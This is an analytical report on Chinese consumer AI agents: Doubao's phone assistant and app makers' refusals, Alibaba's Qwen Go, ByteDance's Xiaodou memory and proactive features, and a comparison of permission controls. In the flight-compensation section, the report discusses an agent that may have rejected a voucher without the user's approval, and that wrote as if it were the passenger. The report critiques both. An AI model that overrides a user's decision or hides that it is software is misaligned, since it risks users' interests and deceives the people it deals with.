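A refusal stops only the assistant, and the phone's owner can still open the app and use it by hand. Honor of Kings was an exception in late September, when it warned some NaviX Ultra owners of an abnormal environment as they logged in, or forced them out of the game. *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* (吕, 2026) reports that ByteDance was discussing the problem with Tencent, whose game rules forbid unauthorised third-party software and systems. Under its own 30-day rule, ByteDance was not operating Tencent's apps at the time, so the game's checks were probably reacting to the phone's software rather than to anything the assistant did.

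The refusals greatly reduce what the assistant can do. 界面新闻's *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手* predicts that ByteDance will rely more on direct connections to services and on functions within the phone if the large apps stay closed. Ma (2026), in *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*, notes that the consumer version already combines simulated taps with what ByteDance calls supported tools. In ByteDance's example, a user says "Book me a car to the office", and the assistant confirms the address, picks a type of car and starts the order. Didi has refused screen operation, according to 东方财富网's *153款App拒绝豆包手机助手操作，阿里腾讯系占比过半* (2026), so the assistant would need another way to book Didi's cars.

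### Qwen Intelligence and Honor

At its Apsara conference on 22 September, Alibaba launched Qwen Intelligence, a package that phone makers can build into their own assistants. "Alibaba will not manufacture phone hardware," Vice President Steven Hoi said there, as quoted in Yicai Global's *Alibaba Launches New Qwen AI Phone Solution With Honor as First Adopter* (2026).

The package includes Qwen models adapted to phones, a framework for running tasks, security functions and a way to divide work between the phone and the cloud. 智东西's *不造手机，阿里凭什么做AI手机“Agent底座”？* (2026) lists three ready-made agents included in it. The Mobile Planner Agent breaks a request into steps, the Mobile-Use Agent carries them out across apps, and the Mobile Creative Agent works on images and video. Of the three, the Mobile-Use Agent is most like Doubao's phone operation.

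Honor is the first customer. Alibaba's announcement, *Alibaba Launches Qwen Intelligence to Power Next-Generation Agentic Smartphones* (Zhang, 2026), names the Magic9 series, due on 28 September, and the Honor Robot Phone as the first devices to use the package. Honor and Alibaba decide together what the models should do within the limits of the phone's battery, memory and response time. They are also adapting the models' visual understanding and screen operation to Honor's operating system, MagicOS.

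Honor already had a capable assistant, YOYO, before Alibaba announced the package. A reporter for 智东西's *巨头鏖战AI智能体终端，用Agent重做一遍操作系统，荣耀先交卷了* (2026) asked it to book a direct evening flight from Beijing to Dali, write a five-day travel plan, save the plan in the notes app and set a reminder to pack. YOYO carried out dozens of steps, and the reporter only had to confirm at the end. YOYO can call more than 700 tools, so it may do much of such an errand without tapping the screen. Honor says that YOYO completes 90.4% of its tasks. An admiring article on 凤凰网科技 reported that figure a week before Qwen Intelligence appeared, so it is little evidence of what Alibaba's package adds.

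It is less clear which apps Qwen Intelligence can act in. Alibaba trained and tested Qwen-UI-Agent, which probably underlies at least part of the package, on more than 100 real phones with over 150 apps, but the owners of those apps may not allow it to operate them on customers' phones. The best-documented example on Honor's side starts in Damai, a ticketing app that Alibaba owns. YOYO looks up when concert tickets go on sale and sets an alarm for five minutes before. It then finds ten of the singer's popular songs and adds everything to the calendar. Apart from Damai, the task needs only a clock, a music app and a calendar, whose developers have little reason to object.

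Alibaba can presumably open Taobao, Alipay and Amap to a partner like Honor, which ByteDance cannot do. Honor also controls its own operating system, whereas ByteDance had to borrow permissions from ZTE. Neither advantage gives Honor access to Tencent's apps. WeChat's link for phone makers' assistants only lets them send messages and start calls.

### Whose permission counts

Agent makers argue that a person who may tap a button may also let software tap it. The China Entrepreneur article quotes five legal scholars, all of whom take roughly this view. One of them, Shi Daxiao of Fudan University, calls an agent the user's "digital double". Another warns that if agents needed permission from the app as well as from the user, they would be more awkward to use and much more expensive to build. (What Chinese law requires is a separate matter.)

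The experience of M153 owners supports part of this argument. They knew what they had bought, gave their permission and missed the function when it stopped. For a taxi or a takeaway, the assistant places an ordinary order that the owner could have placed by hand in a minute or two.

Some of an agent's taps affect people other than its user. An agent that plays a ranked game gives its user an advantage over opponents who play for themselves. One that collects points for watching videos takes money that the app's owner meant to pay for human attention. In WeChat, an agent can read messages from the user's friends, who never agreed to that. ByteDance accepted the first two objections within a week, when it restricted games and rewards. SAEP goes further, because an app owner's refusal now overrides the user's consent even for ordering a taxi. ByteDance may have conceded this to avoid conflict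 rather than because it was persuaded, but it no longer treats the user's permission as enough.

App owners emphasise security. 吕 lists their concerns by type of app: private messages on social networks, payments and refunds in shopping apps, identity checks in banking apps, and cheating in games. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, compares the assistant's access to a master key because it covers the whole screen and every app. App owners also can't easily tell whether a simulated tap comes from a helpful agent or a criminal. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, asks who is responsible for an error when the user did not explicitly approve the action.

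These are good reasons for a bank or a maker of home cameras to refuse. The actual incidents are weaker evidence of danger, because they were mainly logouts, warnings and blocked access. They show that the apps' defences worked, not that the assistant stole from anyone. App owners could also have used SAEP to block only the risky steps, such as payments and deletions, but those on ByteDance's list refused operation altogether. Some may not have trusted a competitor to enforce its own rules, but security alone does not explain why they refused the harmless functions too.

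Loss of control explains more of the list. DeepSeek and Kimi are chatbots and don't handle takeaway orders that an agent could get wrong. Alibaba and Tencent also refused for their own chatbots. For these companies, Doubao is a rival that would stand between them and their users. Varakantham adds that agents threaten advertising income, because people spend less time in an app when software uses it for them.

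Meituan and Didi both joined Tencent's programme for Xiaowei but refused Doubao, so they evidently do not object to agents as such. Xiaowei lets them keep a say in the functions and the payment step, whereas Doubao's screen operation gave them little more than the right to refuse. Alibaba similarly sells screen operation to phone makers while keeping Doubao out of 23 of its own apps.

Varakantham suggests that agent makers could pay for access through proper interfaces, or share revenue with the apps. This would address the complaint about lost income and give app owners a say in what the agent does. But ByteDance would lose the main advantage of operating apps through the screen, which was not having to negotiate with each app's owner first.

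## Carrying out an errand with no fixed steps: Alibaba's Qwen Go

Alibaba had less negotiating to do than ByteDance because it already owned many of the apps needed for errands. Its Qwen app was taking orders through them months before Qwen Go appeared. Besides the taxi and the rice bowl, 申 gives the example of picking out a few summer dresses. In jobs like these, the user can say what they want, the right service is obvious, and the work ends once there is an order to approve.

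In August 2026 Alibaba added support for repeating and longer tasks to its Qwen app. TechNode's *Alibaba Adds Scheduled Tasks and Office Assistant to Qwen App* (2026) lists scheduled tasks, such as compiling industry news or sorting email, and an assistant that connects to notes, calendars and email and can operate a browser. Users could also start a task on a phone and have a PC carry it out.

The same month brought news of an open platform, on which outside companies build their own agents for people to use inside the Qwen app. The first partners came from more than ten sectors, according to China Economic Review's *Alibaba opens Qwen to AI agent developers* (2026). They included the courier SF Express, the home-rental company Ziroom and the appliance maker Midea. SF's agent can recall a customer's saved address and arrange a delivery from a request in ordinary language. One from Yingmi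 Fund suggests investments based on what the customer already holds. (Alibaba had begun opening the app earlier. A headline in 每日经济新闻 on 3 June already announced full access for outside agents and skills.)

As with Tencent's mini programs, the owner of the service has agreed to take part. But the partners seem to do more of the work themselves, since SF supplies a whole agent and not just functions for someone else's model to call. SF's agent only sends parcels, a task SF chose in advance, so a customer with a different problem has to go elsewhere.

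### Why a claim is harder than an order

A taxi order needs a pick-up point, a destination and a type of car, but a passenger claiming money for a late flight usually starts with less information. They may not remember the flight, or know whether to complain to the airline or to the site that sold the ticket. There is also no single page for getting the money. An agent may have to search old orders, call a number, get through a recorded menu or find a chat window, and it can only learn which of these works by trying them.

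The company the agent deals with also has different interests. A taxi firm wants the order to go through, whereas an airline saves money if the claim fails. The airline can refuse, offer less, or offer something other than money, such as a voucher. This makes it hard for the agent to tell when it has finished, because only the user can say whether an offer is good enough.

Such an agent might be useful partly because the sums are often small. 申 argues that people give up on small claims because they aren't worth the effort, so an agent that takes over the searching and waiting could recover money that people wouldn't otherwise pursue.

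### Seventy yuan for a late flight

Qwen Go's best-known errand is a claim of this sort, shown in a video that a tester shared. In the fullest account, by 申, the user had booked return flights between Lanzhou and Hangzhou and remembered that one had left late, but not which one. The user asked Qwen Go to discuss compensation with customer service in the app.

Qwen Go opened the booking platform on a cloud computer, logged in and found four orders, each with a different airline. No label showed which flight had been late, so the agent checked the orders one at a time. Using replies from customer service, it concluded that the late flight was China Eastern MU2445.

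The agent then tried to phone the airline, but a fault in the outgoing call and an automated voice system kept it from reaching a person. It went back to the order page, looked for another way to reach one, and continued by text chat.

After the agent made the user's case, customer service offered flight vouchers worth 70 yuan in total, about ten dollars. The user did not want vouchers, so the agent returned to the chat and wrote in the user's name, "I explicitly refuse vouchers and accept only cash compensation!" Several rounds later, the company agreed to pay the same amount in cash, which went to the user's Alipay account.

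Other reports, including 每日经济新闻 and the Yangtse Evening Post's *个人专属AI助理「千问Go！」来了* (2026), quote a shorter request that leaves out the two cities and the instruction to use the app. This makes the search look a little harder than it was, because an agent that knows the route can ignore every other trip in the account.

### Who refused the voucher

The reports also disagree on a more important point, whether the user or the agent rejected the voucher. In 申's account, the user turned it down and the agent passed the refusal on. 每日经济新闻 reports that the agent pressed for cash when customer service proposed a voucher, and the Yangtse Evening Post also describes Qwen Go demanding cash on the spot. TechNode's short English summary, *Alibaba prepares Qwen Go personal AI assistant for claims, bookings and shopping* (2026), omits the voucher and describes the agent negotiating 70 yuan in cash.

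Turning down an offer carries some risk, because the company might withdraw it and pay nothing. An agent that reports the offer and waits has done the tedious part and left the decision to the user. If it refuses the offer without being asked, it risks the user's compensation on a guess that the user prefers cash. Most people would forgive this over ten dollars, but they might not if the agent had turned down an insurer's settlement or a hotel's offer of another date.

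申's version is more likely. It is more detailed, and it explains how the others could have arisen. The agent did type the demand for cash, so someone summarising the chat could easily credit it with the idea. A reporter would also have little reason to invent the user's intervention, since it makes the agent look less independent. If 申 is right, the case shows that the agent was persistent in finding a route and arguing a position, but not that it had good judgement about which offer to accept.

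### The price refund and the other launch examples

The 52-yuan refund on the titanium wok appeared in the same coverage, but it was an easier job. A fixed Taobao rule determines whether an item qualifies, the purchase records are all in one account, and the agent didn't have to persuade anyone. Taobao could make the same comparison with ordinary software and refund the difference automatically, but it would then also have to pay buyers who forget to claim.

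Alibaba's other launch examples involve more than one company or more than one condition:

- **Car servicing.** The user names the car, the branch and the time, and Qwen Go phones the repair chain Tuhu for a quote and an appointment.
- **Badminton.** It books a court at a chosen venue, for a set length of time and in the user's preferred slots.
- **A fridge.** It compares prices for the same model on Taobao, takes account of subsidies, coupons, trade-in value and delivery fees, and alerts the user when the total falls below 4,500 yuan.

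ITBear's *千问回应"千问 Go！"传闻* (2026) also lists restaurant bookings and job applications. These examples mostly describe what the agent is for. In the car example, 每日经济新闻 reports only that Qwen Go tried to contact the service provider, and gives no outcome.

At least five outlets carried the flight story on 13 October, but they all described the same flight. It shows that the whole chain can work, including the switch to text chat after the phone call failed. But like the wok refund, it is a success that a tester chose to share, so it is very poor evidence of how often the chain works. Even if Qwen Go succeeded only once in 20 attempts, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of 50 testers trying one errand each would have a success to share. The accounts also omit how long the claim took, so it is hard to judge how much effort the user saved.

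### A phone and a computer in the cloud

智东西 got access on 2 November and published a hands-on test the next day. The test gives a better idea of ordinary use because the tester picked the tasks and also described the awkward parts. Qwen Go appears as a mode at the top of the Qwen app. A tab marked "cloud" offers a cloud phone, a cloud computer and the option of connecting a home computer.

The cloud phone and cloud computer are virtual devices in Alibaba's data centres, each with a few apps that Qwen Go can operate. The phone has Taobao and the ticketing app Damai, among others, and the computer has the Chrome browser, the programming tool VS Code and Quark, Alibaba's search and storage app. The agent presumably works the phone apps much as the Doubao assistant does, by reading the screen and tapping. But because Alibaba runs the cloud phone, it needs no special permissions from a handset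 maker, and users can keep using their own phones while the agent works.

A cloud phone starts without any of the user's logins. For Taobao, the user can send the agent a phone number and verification code, or log in by hand on the cloud phone. Sending the code is quicker, but it gives the agent a code meant to prove that the user is present. Damai does not let the agent log in, for security reasons, so the user has to do it, even though Alibaba owns Damai. Quark can link directly to the app on the user's phone, but the tester had to scan a code and log in again through the browser to look at the files on the cloud computer.

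The user can watch what happens on these machines and take over at any time. The tester asked for a decent 4K monitor to go with a Mac mini. Qwen Go searched Taobao on the cloud phone and gave the tester three monitors to choose from. It then created the order but could not pay for it. The unpaid order appeared when the tester opened Taobao, because an unpaid order belongs to the Taobao account and not to the device that placed it.

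The cloud machines run around the clock, so Qwen Go can keep working after the user closes the app. It can download files, write code or check a page every day. It has to stop when the user has to do something, such as pay or log in to Damai. If an app logs the user out overnight, a daily check will presumably fail until the user logs in again.

智东西 also asked Qwen Go to review the year's spending and travel, and to support every conclusion with real data. Qwen Go used the cloud phone to collect records from Taobao and the map app Amap. One of its findings was that the shopping cart was "rotting", because shops had withdrawn so many of the items in it. The tester complained that Qwen Go could draw on few sources of data. A review like this therefore misses anything bought through JD.com or Meituan. The tester also complained of delays and clumsy operation, but the overall verdict was favourable.

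### Apps made to order

The cloud machines also supply data for My Apps, which builds a small app from a description. 财经网's *「千问Go!」上线“我的应用”，支持搭建长期、可分享的专属应用* (2026) reported the feature on 23 October. Meoo, an app-building service from Alibaba Cloud, writes the app, sets up its database and puts it online. Users can make, for example, an event sign-up page or a tool for booking fitness classes. They can share the result, whereas only the maker can use a tool built with Xiaowei.

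With permission, such an app can use the owner's records from Taobao, Amap, Damai and Quark's online storage. One example in IT之家 turns old Damai orders into an album of ticket stubs.

智东西's tester asked for something more demanding: an app to watch for and help secure concert tickets for six acts, with the route and cost of each trip from Beijing. Qwen Go took the dates from Damai, built the app and set up a daily task to refresh the information. The errand had in effect become a small program that runs by itself, so the agent no longer needs to work out the steps again every morning. Qwen Go still can't buy the tickets itself, because of Damai's login rule and because it can't make payments.

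### Model, memory and services

Jiang Guanjun, who leads work on AI algorithms at Alibaba's Qwen business group, described the thinking behind the product at the China National Computer Congress on 22 October. According to 爱范儿's *千问蒋冠军* (2026), Jiang said a true personal agent should create new value and offer personal service without waiting to be asked. He said it needs a model, memory and an ecosystem of services it can act through, and should combine them to find the best way to solve each problem.

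In the flight claim, for example, the model had to infer which flight was late and find another route when the phone call failed. To act at all, the agent needed access to services, including a booking platform, a customer service chat and an Alipay account to receive the money. It apparently made little use of memory. With a record of the user's trips, it might have known at once which flight had been late. If it had also known that this user never takes vouchers, it would have had some basis for refusing one without asking.

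Memory is also the part of the framework with the least public evidence. At launch, 每日经济新闻 observed that the shared cases showed the agent following conditions a person had stated, such as a budget, but that real use had yet to show whether it could learn and remember someone's habits.

Jiang also said that a personal agent could in theory solve close to 100% of everyday problems in work, study and life. The summary doesn't define what counts as a problem or a solution, so nobody could test that figure. It also seems too high for errands that depend on other people. Even if a better model found the right person to ask more often, an airline could still reject a well-argued claim, and a badminton hall could still be full.

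### Who can use Qwen Go

The Qwen team announced Qwen Go through its official WeChat account on 13 October, after a morning of press reports. The team said it was not a separate app and that people could apply for access inside the Qwen app. 三言科技's *千问推出个人AI助理「千问Go！」* (2026) describes a waiting list. According to ITBear, the team planned to admit people in batches and use their feedback to improve the product.

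Ten days later, 财经网 reported that Alibaba was admitting users faster to My Apps and to Cloud Pro, the version with the cloud machines. In early November, 智东西 still described the product as invitation-only. By 11 November, Alibaba was also selling three tiers of membership, according to ITBear's *千问Go！会员限时优惠13日24点截止，首月最低9.9元* (2026).

Calling was the first part of Qwen Go to open to all users. Alibaba made the service available to them free of charge on 25 November, as 袁 (2026) reported in *千问Go全面开放免费代打电话服务*. The user says whom to call and why, and authorises the call. Qwen Go can then book a private room at a restaurant, ask a hotel about lost property or find out from a courier where a parcel is, and it reports back afterwards. Users can also schedule calls for later. Qwen Go identifies itself as an AI assistant on the call, and a safety system screens requests and blocks risky ones, according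 to 可 (2026) in *千问Go全面开放免费代打电话服务，支持订餐厅、找快递、寻失物*.

Calling lets the agent deal with businesses that have neither built functions for it nor put their services in an app it can operate. A small restaurant, for example, only has to answer the phone. Large companies may be harder to reach this way, as the airline's voice system was in the flight case, and Alibaba's examples for the new service are mostly calls that a person is likely to answer. The agent also has less to check after a call, because a table booked by phone may be recorded only in the restaurant's own book, while a Taobao order appears in the user's account.

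As reported, the rule about the agent identifying itself applies to calls. In the flight claim, the agent typed "I" as if it were the passenger, and it is unclear whether customer service knew it was dealing with software.

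## Remembering the user and acting unprompted: ByteDance's Spell and Xiaodou

ByteDance has made memory and unprompted action central to Xiaodou, the app it opened to invited users on 24 November 2026. An agent that remembers its user's trips might, for example, offer to file a claim for a late flight before the user asks.

### From Spell to a separate app

All press reports about Spell, from the April tests to the later work with the Doubao chatbot team, relied on unnamed sources. 卜 reports a plan to integrate Spell closely with the chatbot team's technology in *加入个人AI Agent大战！豆包被曝将推个人助理产品“Spell”，4月已内测*. Presumably, the phone assistant team contributed its experience with software that carries out tasks, and the chatbot team contributed conversational ability and existing user accounts.

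The name Xiaodou appeared in the press on 30 September. IT之家's *消息称豆包AI个人助手产品叫作“小豆”，计划推出独立App* (2026) relayed a report that ByteDance planned a separate app and had settled on the name over the summer holidays, but TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly tests standalone Doubao personal assistant app* (2026) called the name tentative. If the summer date is right, the product had its name before Muse came out on 8 September, which would be further evidence that Muse sped up an existing project.

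ByteDance calls Xiaodou an "exploratory product" focused on proactive service, memory and carrying out tasks, according to 每日经济新闻. 北京商报 lists five abilities: errands from a one-sentence request, reminders, unprompted content, long-term goals and a personal memory. The App Store page also lists parcel queries, returns and after-sales questions, according to 凤凰网科技, and shows three paid plans in addition to a free one.

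None of these launch reports mentions Spell, so its link to Xiaodou still depends on the September sources. But those sources correctly reported the name and the separate app eight weeks before the launch, which makes the rest of their account more believable.

Each new user gets one invitation code to pass on. 科技狐, a technology account on the portal Phoenix, found people reselling codes and a website dedicated to searching for them.

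### What Xiaodou can draw on

Xiaodou has four tabs, for chatting, suggestions, tasks in progress and what the app has recorded about the user. On launch day, the last tab already contained a detailed profile of 爱范儿's reviewer, because the reviewer had logged in with an existing Doubao account. The profile covered commercial copywriting, AI product tests and a recent experiment in simulating cloth, but got some details of the reviewer's job wrong.

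Chat history leaves out most of a person's life, so Xiaodou also asks for access to other sources. Reviewers could connect their contacts, call records, calendar, text messages and location, as well as these larger collections of data:

| Source | What Xiaodou used it for | Limits in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Douyin | Viewing history, saved videos, the user's own posts, prices in its shop | No play counts for the user's videos; price alerts only for Douyin's shop |
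| Feishu, ByteDance's work app | Documents, tables, meetings and to-do lists | Finished projects can look unfinished |
| Apple Health | Sleep and exercise data from a watch | Without a connected device, the user has to report by hand |

ByteDance has not connected all of its own products to Xiaodou. The assistant told 凤凰网科技's reviewer that it could not read personal data from the company's video editor, news app or novel-reading app.

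Xiaodou also has plug-ins for outside services, including Amap's taxi booking, Tencent Docs and Alibaba's DingTalk. Amap is one of the apps that did not allow the Doubao phone assistant to operate their screens, so Alibaba apparently objects less to agents that use a plug-in. 王 and 白 (2026), in *AI应用速评(9)*, a note from the investment bank CICC, consider Xiaodou the steadier of ByteDance's two approaches because it doesn't need special permissions from a phone's operating system, but they say it still connects to too few outside apps. For example, a user who wants the cheapest mouse in China can only have Xiaodou watch the price in one shop.

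### How an agent's memory works

A language model does not normally change as someone talks to it. Separate software keeps notes about the user and shows the model the ones that seem relevant. A typical system works like this:

1. **Storing.** After a conversation, a model writes short notes, such as "opened a bag of cat food on 1 November". Some notes record what the user said, and others record what the model inferred, such as "has one cat".
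2. **Retrieving.** When a new request arrives, the software searches the notes. A common method turns each note and the request into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then picks the notes closest to the request, and may favour recent ones.
3. **Using.** The software adds those notes to the request, and the model reads everything together.
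4. **Correcting.** If the user says that something has changed, the software should replace the old note. The user may also be able to edit or delete notes directly.

The search in the second step selects notes by subject, so it can return notes that are no longer true. 爱范儿's essay on agent memory gives the example of someone who saved hard last year to buy a flat and this year wants to spend freely on a holiday. If that person asked for hotels, the search would return the note about saving, because both concern money, and the agent might suggest a hostel.

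Inferred notes can be wrong from the start. The essay gives the example of a tired employee who tells Xiaodou late at night, "I never want to do this lousy job again!" A person would take this as a complaint, but an agent might record it as a career plan and send job advertisements every morning. Unlike a bad search engine answer, which affects one search, a bad note can affect restaurant bookings, schedules and news for months, and the user may never learn why.

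The essay relays recommendations from a workshop report that Stanford's Digital Economy Lab published this year, which says every note should carry its source, its date and a measure of its reliability. The system should also separate what the user stated from what the model guessed, and users should be able to read, change and erase the notes. The agent can then use the date to give less weight to a year-old budget, and the user can see from the source that "wants to leave job" came from a single remark at midnight.

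Notes derived from a conversation may remain in the agent's memory after the user deletes the conversation. If the user deletes a note but leaves its source document in a connected account, the agent can read the document again and write the same note.

ByteDance has disclosed little about how Xiaodou does any of this. Its launch announcement, as reported in the press, explains what memory is for but not how the software selects notes, how long it keeps them or whether it labels guesses. 爱范儿's reviewer found that users can correct the summary in ordinary language and update their preferences. ChatGPT has a screen that shows why it recalled something and lets the user correct it.

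凤凰网科技's reviewer received a reply from Xiaodou saying that old records can cause outdated reminders and mistaken assumptions, and should be cleared out regularly. The advice is sensible, but a model's description of its own software can be wrong, so the reply is no substitute for documentation from ByteDance.

### Acting without a request

An unprompted action starts with a trigger, such as a date, a price or a health reading. The agent then has to decide whether the trigger is worth interrupting the user for. If it is, the agent can suggest an action or take it.

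Xiaodou sent 科技狐's reviewer two helpful messages without being asked, and the reviewer was delighted with both. The first came in the morning, after Xiaodou read data from the reviewer's watch that showed a bad night's sleep. It offered some advice, and the reviewer set a reminder to go to bed early with one tap. Later, Xiaodou noticed a text message about a parcel that the reviewer had failed to collect after working late, and it sent a reminder the next day.

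Under a simple rule, an agent interrupts the user when a message's expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. If a message has a probability *p* of being useful, a useful message brings a benefit *B*, and a useless one does harm *C*, interrupting is worthwhile when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*). For example, if a useful parcel reminder saves ten minutes and a useless one wastes one minute, the agent should send it when the chance that it is useful exceeds 1/11, or about 9%.

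An agent needs to be much more certain before it acts. If ordering something unasked saves the user two minutes, but returning a wrong order takes half an hour, the chance of being right has to exceed 30/32, or about 94%. So an agent that isn't sure should usually ask first. These figures are illustrative, and ByteDance has not published the rule Xiaodou uses. This calculation also leaves out the fact that false alarms lead people to stop reading the messages.

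An assistant can easily decide when to message a user who has already said what should trigger a message. When 爱范儿's reviewer asked Xiaodou to monitor a product on Douyin, it asked which version and what target price before starting. The reviewer also set a health goal of being asleep by 11:30, getting up at about 7:30 and exercising three times a week, with a report every Monday at nine. Because no watch was connected, Xiaodou suggested that the reviewer describe each day's sleep and exercise aloud.

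Triggers that the agent finds by itself are riskier. Just after 凤凰网科技's reviewer connected a Feishu account, Xiaodou sent a reminder that an AI video project still lacked five high-priority pictures. It also listed the missing original posts and the links that needed rechecking. The reviewer was impressed, having never mentioned the project to Xiaodou, but the project was already finished and nobody had updated the document.

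Xiaodou read the document correctly but wrongly assumed that the project was still active because the document was unfinished. The reviewer may never have written down that the project was over, so a better search might not have helped. But Xiaodou could have asked whether the project was still active before listing the gaps. The reviewer's Feishu account also contains abandoned topics and passing ideas, and any of them could trigger a similar reminder.

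Xiaodou can also give too much weight to the data it has. The same reviewer posts videos about working life on Douyin, and Xiaodou kept offering ideas about job interviews based on that account, although it is only one part of the reviewer's work. But the same data also led to a suggestion that the reviewer valued. Xiaodou detected that the reviewer had watched more than 20 videos about a contest for creators and had not posted for over seven weeks, so it summarised the contest's rules and deadline and proposed two videos to make.

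Xiaodou's work became harder to track as it did more. It put 24 Douyin videos into a Feishu table and compiled a research summary in a little over ten minutes, but the results arrived in the middle of a chat about something else, and the reviewer had to scroll back to find them. 卫夕指北 had predicted a similar problem with Xiaowei's single window. Xiaodou has a separate page for tasks, but not every job appears there. When the reviewer complained, it recommended labelling tasks and archiving them regularly. The reviewer questioned why an assistant meant to manage a user's work should create this extra work.

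### The cat-food demonstration

In ByteDance's launch video, as the Yangtse Evening Post describes it, Xiaodou remembers when the user opened a bag of cat food, estimates from daily use how much is left, and asks whether to buy more. Once the user agrees, it places the order and sets a reminder for the following month.

The newspaper's account gives no amounts, but a made-up example shows how the estimate works. Suppose the user opened a two-kilogram bag on 1 November and the cat eats 60 grams a day:

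1. **The remembered date.** Xiaodou finds its note that the user opened the bag on 1 November.
2. **The estimate.** 2,000 grams divided by 60 is about 33 days, so the food should run out around 4 December.
3. **The question.** Delivery takes a few days, so Xiaodou asks on 29 November whether to reorder.
4. **The order.** The user says yes, and Xiaodou buys another bag.
5. **The next reminder.** Xiaodou sets it for late December.

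If the cat actually eats 75 grams a day, the bag lasts less than 27 days and is empty by 28 November, the day before Xiaodou asks. The user has to rush to a shop and probably trusts the reminder less. If the cat eats only 50 grams a day, the bag lasts 40 days and Xiaodou asks about a week too soon, but the user can say no or keep a spare bag. Running out is worse than buying early, so the agent should lean towards asking too soon.

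The monthly reminder can also lead the user to gradually overstock. If each bag lasts 33 days and the user approves an order every 30, three days' worth of food is left over each time, which adds up to about one extra bag after ten orders. Xiaodou could avoid this by asking when the user opened the new bag and counting from that date.

Because the user has to approve the order, a wrong estimate does little harm, but a wrong assumption about the cat could do more. If a vet has put the cat on a special diet, a user who approves out of habit gets the wrong food. If the cat has died, Xiaodou's question is itself painful.

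In one of the video's other examples, the user sets a goal of losing eight kilograms in three months, and Xiaodou turns it into daily calorie records and step reminders. In another, the user tells Xiaodou to send out the final version of some materials by four o'clock, and it sends a reminder and then delivers the file on time. The user has approved the sending in advance, but perhaps not the particular file. If Xiaodou chose an old version, just as it mistook an old project for a current one, the recipient would have the wrong document before the user noticed. Showing the file's name and date in the reminder would make that less likely.

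### When a restaurant answers the phone

Xiaodou can also phone businesses, using ByteDance's system rather than the customer's phone. It handles restaurant and travel bookings, parcel collection, repairs and cleaning, according to a fuller copy of 爱范儿's review. The user names a business or describes a task, and Xiaodou looks up the number. It doesn't accept numbers typed in by the user, or call private or foreign numbers. These limits presumably make it harder to use Xiaodou to pester people.

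The three reviews describe five attempts:

| Reviewer | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 爱范儿 | A table for two or three at six that evening | The restaurant explained that no booking was necessary |
| 凤凰网科技 | Prices and times of adult swimming lessons | Xiaodou refused, because it does not cover courses |
| 凤凰网科技 | Whether a restaurant takes telephone bookings for two | The restaurant hung up while Xiaodou was checking its name |
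| 科技狐 | Whether a restaurant needs bookings and accepts group-buying vouchers | The restaurant hung up on finding that the caller was an AI |
| 科技狐 | A second restaurant | Someone picked up but gave no reply |

The successful call lasted about 54 seconds. Xiaodou said it was an AI and was recording the call, then asked whether there was space and whether it needed to hold a table or leave a name. Users can read a transcript afterwards. After the failed calls, 科技狐's reviewer still got a report with the restaurant's number, which made it easy to call the restaurant directly.

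Only one of the four calls produced a useful answer, but four calls are far too few to estimate a success rate. The results are still better evidence of ordinary use than the successes Qwen Go's testers chose to share, because the reviewers chose the calls themselves and reported the failures. The failed calls ended before Xiaodou could ask much, so a better model might not have helped.

The restaurants had reasons to hang up. Staff get many automated sales calls, some of them fraudulent, and can't tell whether a real customer is behind the voice. 凤凰网科技's reviewer imagines someone who has an AI ask ten restaurants about tables and then picks one, which saves the customer time but wastes the time of staff at the other nine.

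Xiaodou could probably keep more people on the line by hiding that it is an AI, but that would deceive them. Meta has tested using human staff instead for some of Muse's phone tasks, according to a September Reuters report that the same reviewer recalls. Human callers may get past suspicious restaurants, but using them brings back the labour that the agent was supposed to save.

The reviewer would rather see agents connect directly to booking and stock systems. That resembles Tencent's approach in WeChat and would work for large chains, but an agent would still have to call a small restaurant without such a system.

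### The cost of changing assistants

The more an assistant remembers about a user, the harder it becomes for the user to switch to another company's. A new agent may run on a better model, but it has no record of which relative can't digest milk or which diets the user has given up, so staying with a worse assistant can be more convenient. 王 and 白 expect this memory to help companies keep customers and persuade them to pay.

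Google has tried to make it easier to switch to its assistant, Gemini. Users can paste in a description of themselves written by their old assistant, or upload their old chats. 爱范儿 doubts that this is enough, because past conversations do not show which habits still apply.

The Stanford report describes how a portable memory could belong to the user, with each service reading only what it needs. A restaurant agent, for example, could see a list of foods to avoid but not a full medical report. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, has for years promoted a similar idea called Solid, which keeps each person's data in a store they control. The large platforms have not adopted it, and the report suggests they are unlikely to. So far, Xiaodou's memory also seems tied to its own platform. Its first summary of 爱范儿's reviewer came from the reviewer's Doubao account, so someone switching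 from Qwen would start with much less.

### Into the main Doubao app

ByteDance says it will gradually bring Xiaodou's abilities to the main Doubao app. The separate Xiaodou app lets it test them on a smaller group first. ByteDance has not given a timetable for particular features or for opening Xiaodou to everyone, according to TechNode's *ByteDance opens invitation-only beta for Xiaodou personal AI assistant* (2026).

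Doubao had 419 million monthly users in September, according to QuestMobile, a research firm cited by 凤凰网科技. If one in a hundred of them had Xiaodou call a restaurant once a week, restaurants would receive about four million calls a week from it. Reminders and price alerts that users set themselves would be easier to move first, since they don't require a stranger to cooperate or the assistant to guess which projects still matter.

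## Limiting what the agent may do: consent, payments, data and attacks

Each of these agents can do some things freely, must ask the user before doing others, and cannot do a few at all. Xiaodou, for example, asks before it orders cat food, but once the user has connected their text messages, it can read them without asking again. The companies set these limits differently.

### The controls compared

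| Product | What it may read | What the user must approve or do | What it may not do | How to watch or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaowei | Moments, the user's payment and exercise records, and any chat or page where the user calls it up | Approve messages and red packets; type a password for transfers; make the final payment | Read chats unprompted; use mini programs whose owners have not opted in | The user checks a prepared order on a card or page before paying |
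| Qwen Go | Records from Taobao, Amap, Damai and Quark, with permission; whatever is on its cloud phone and computer | Pay; log in to Damai; authorise phone calls | Pay by itself; make calls that a safety system considers risky | Its steps are visible on screen, and the user can step in or stop it at any time |
| Xiaodou | Connected sources such as Douyin, Feishu, health data, text messages and location | Approve an order | Call private or foreign numbers, or numbers the user types in | The user can change or pause tasks on a separate page and read call transcripts |
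| Doubao phone assistant | The screen of any app it may operate | Start the task and grant permission | Operate apps whose owners have refused | The user can interrupt it, and the phone's system records each request |

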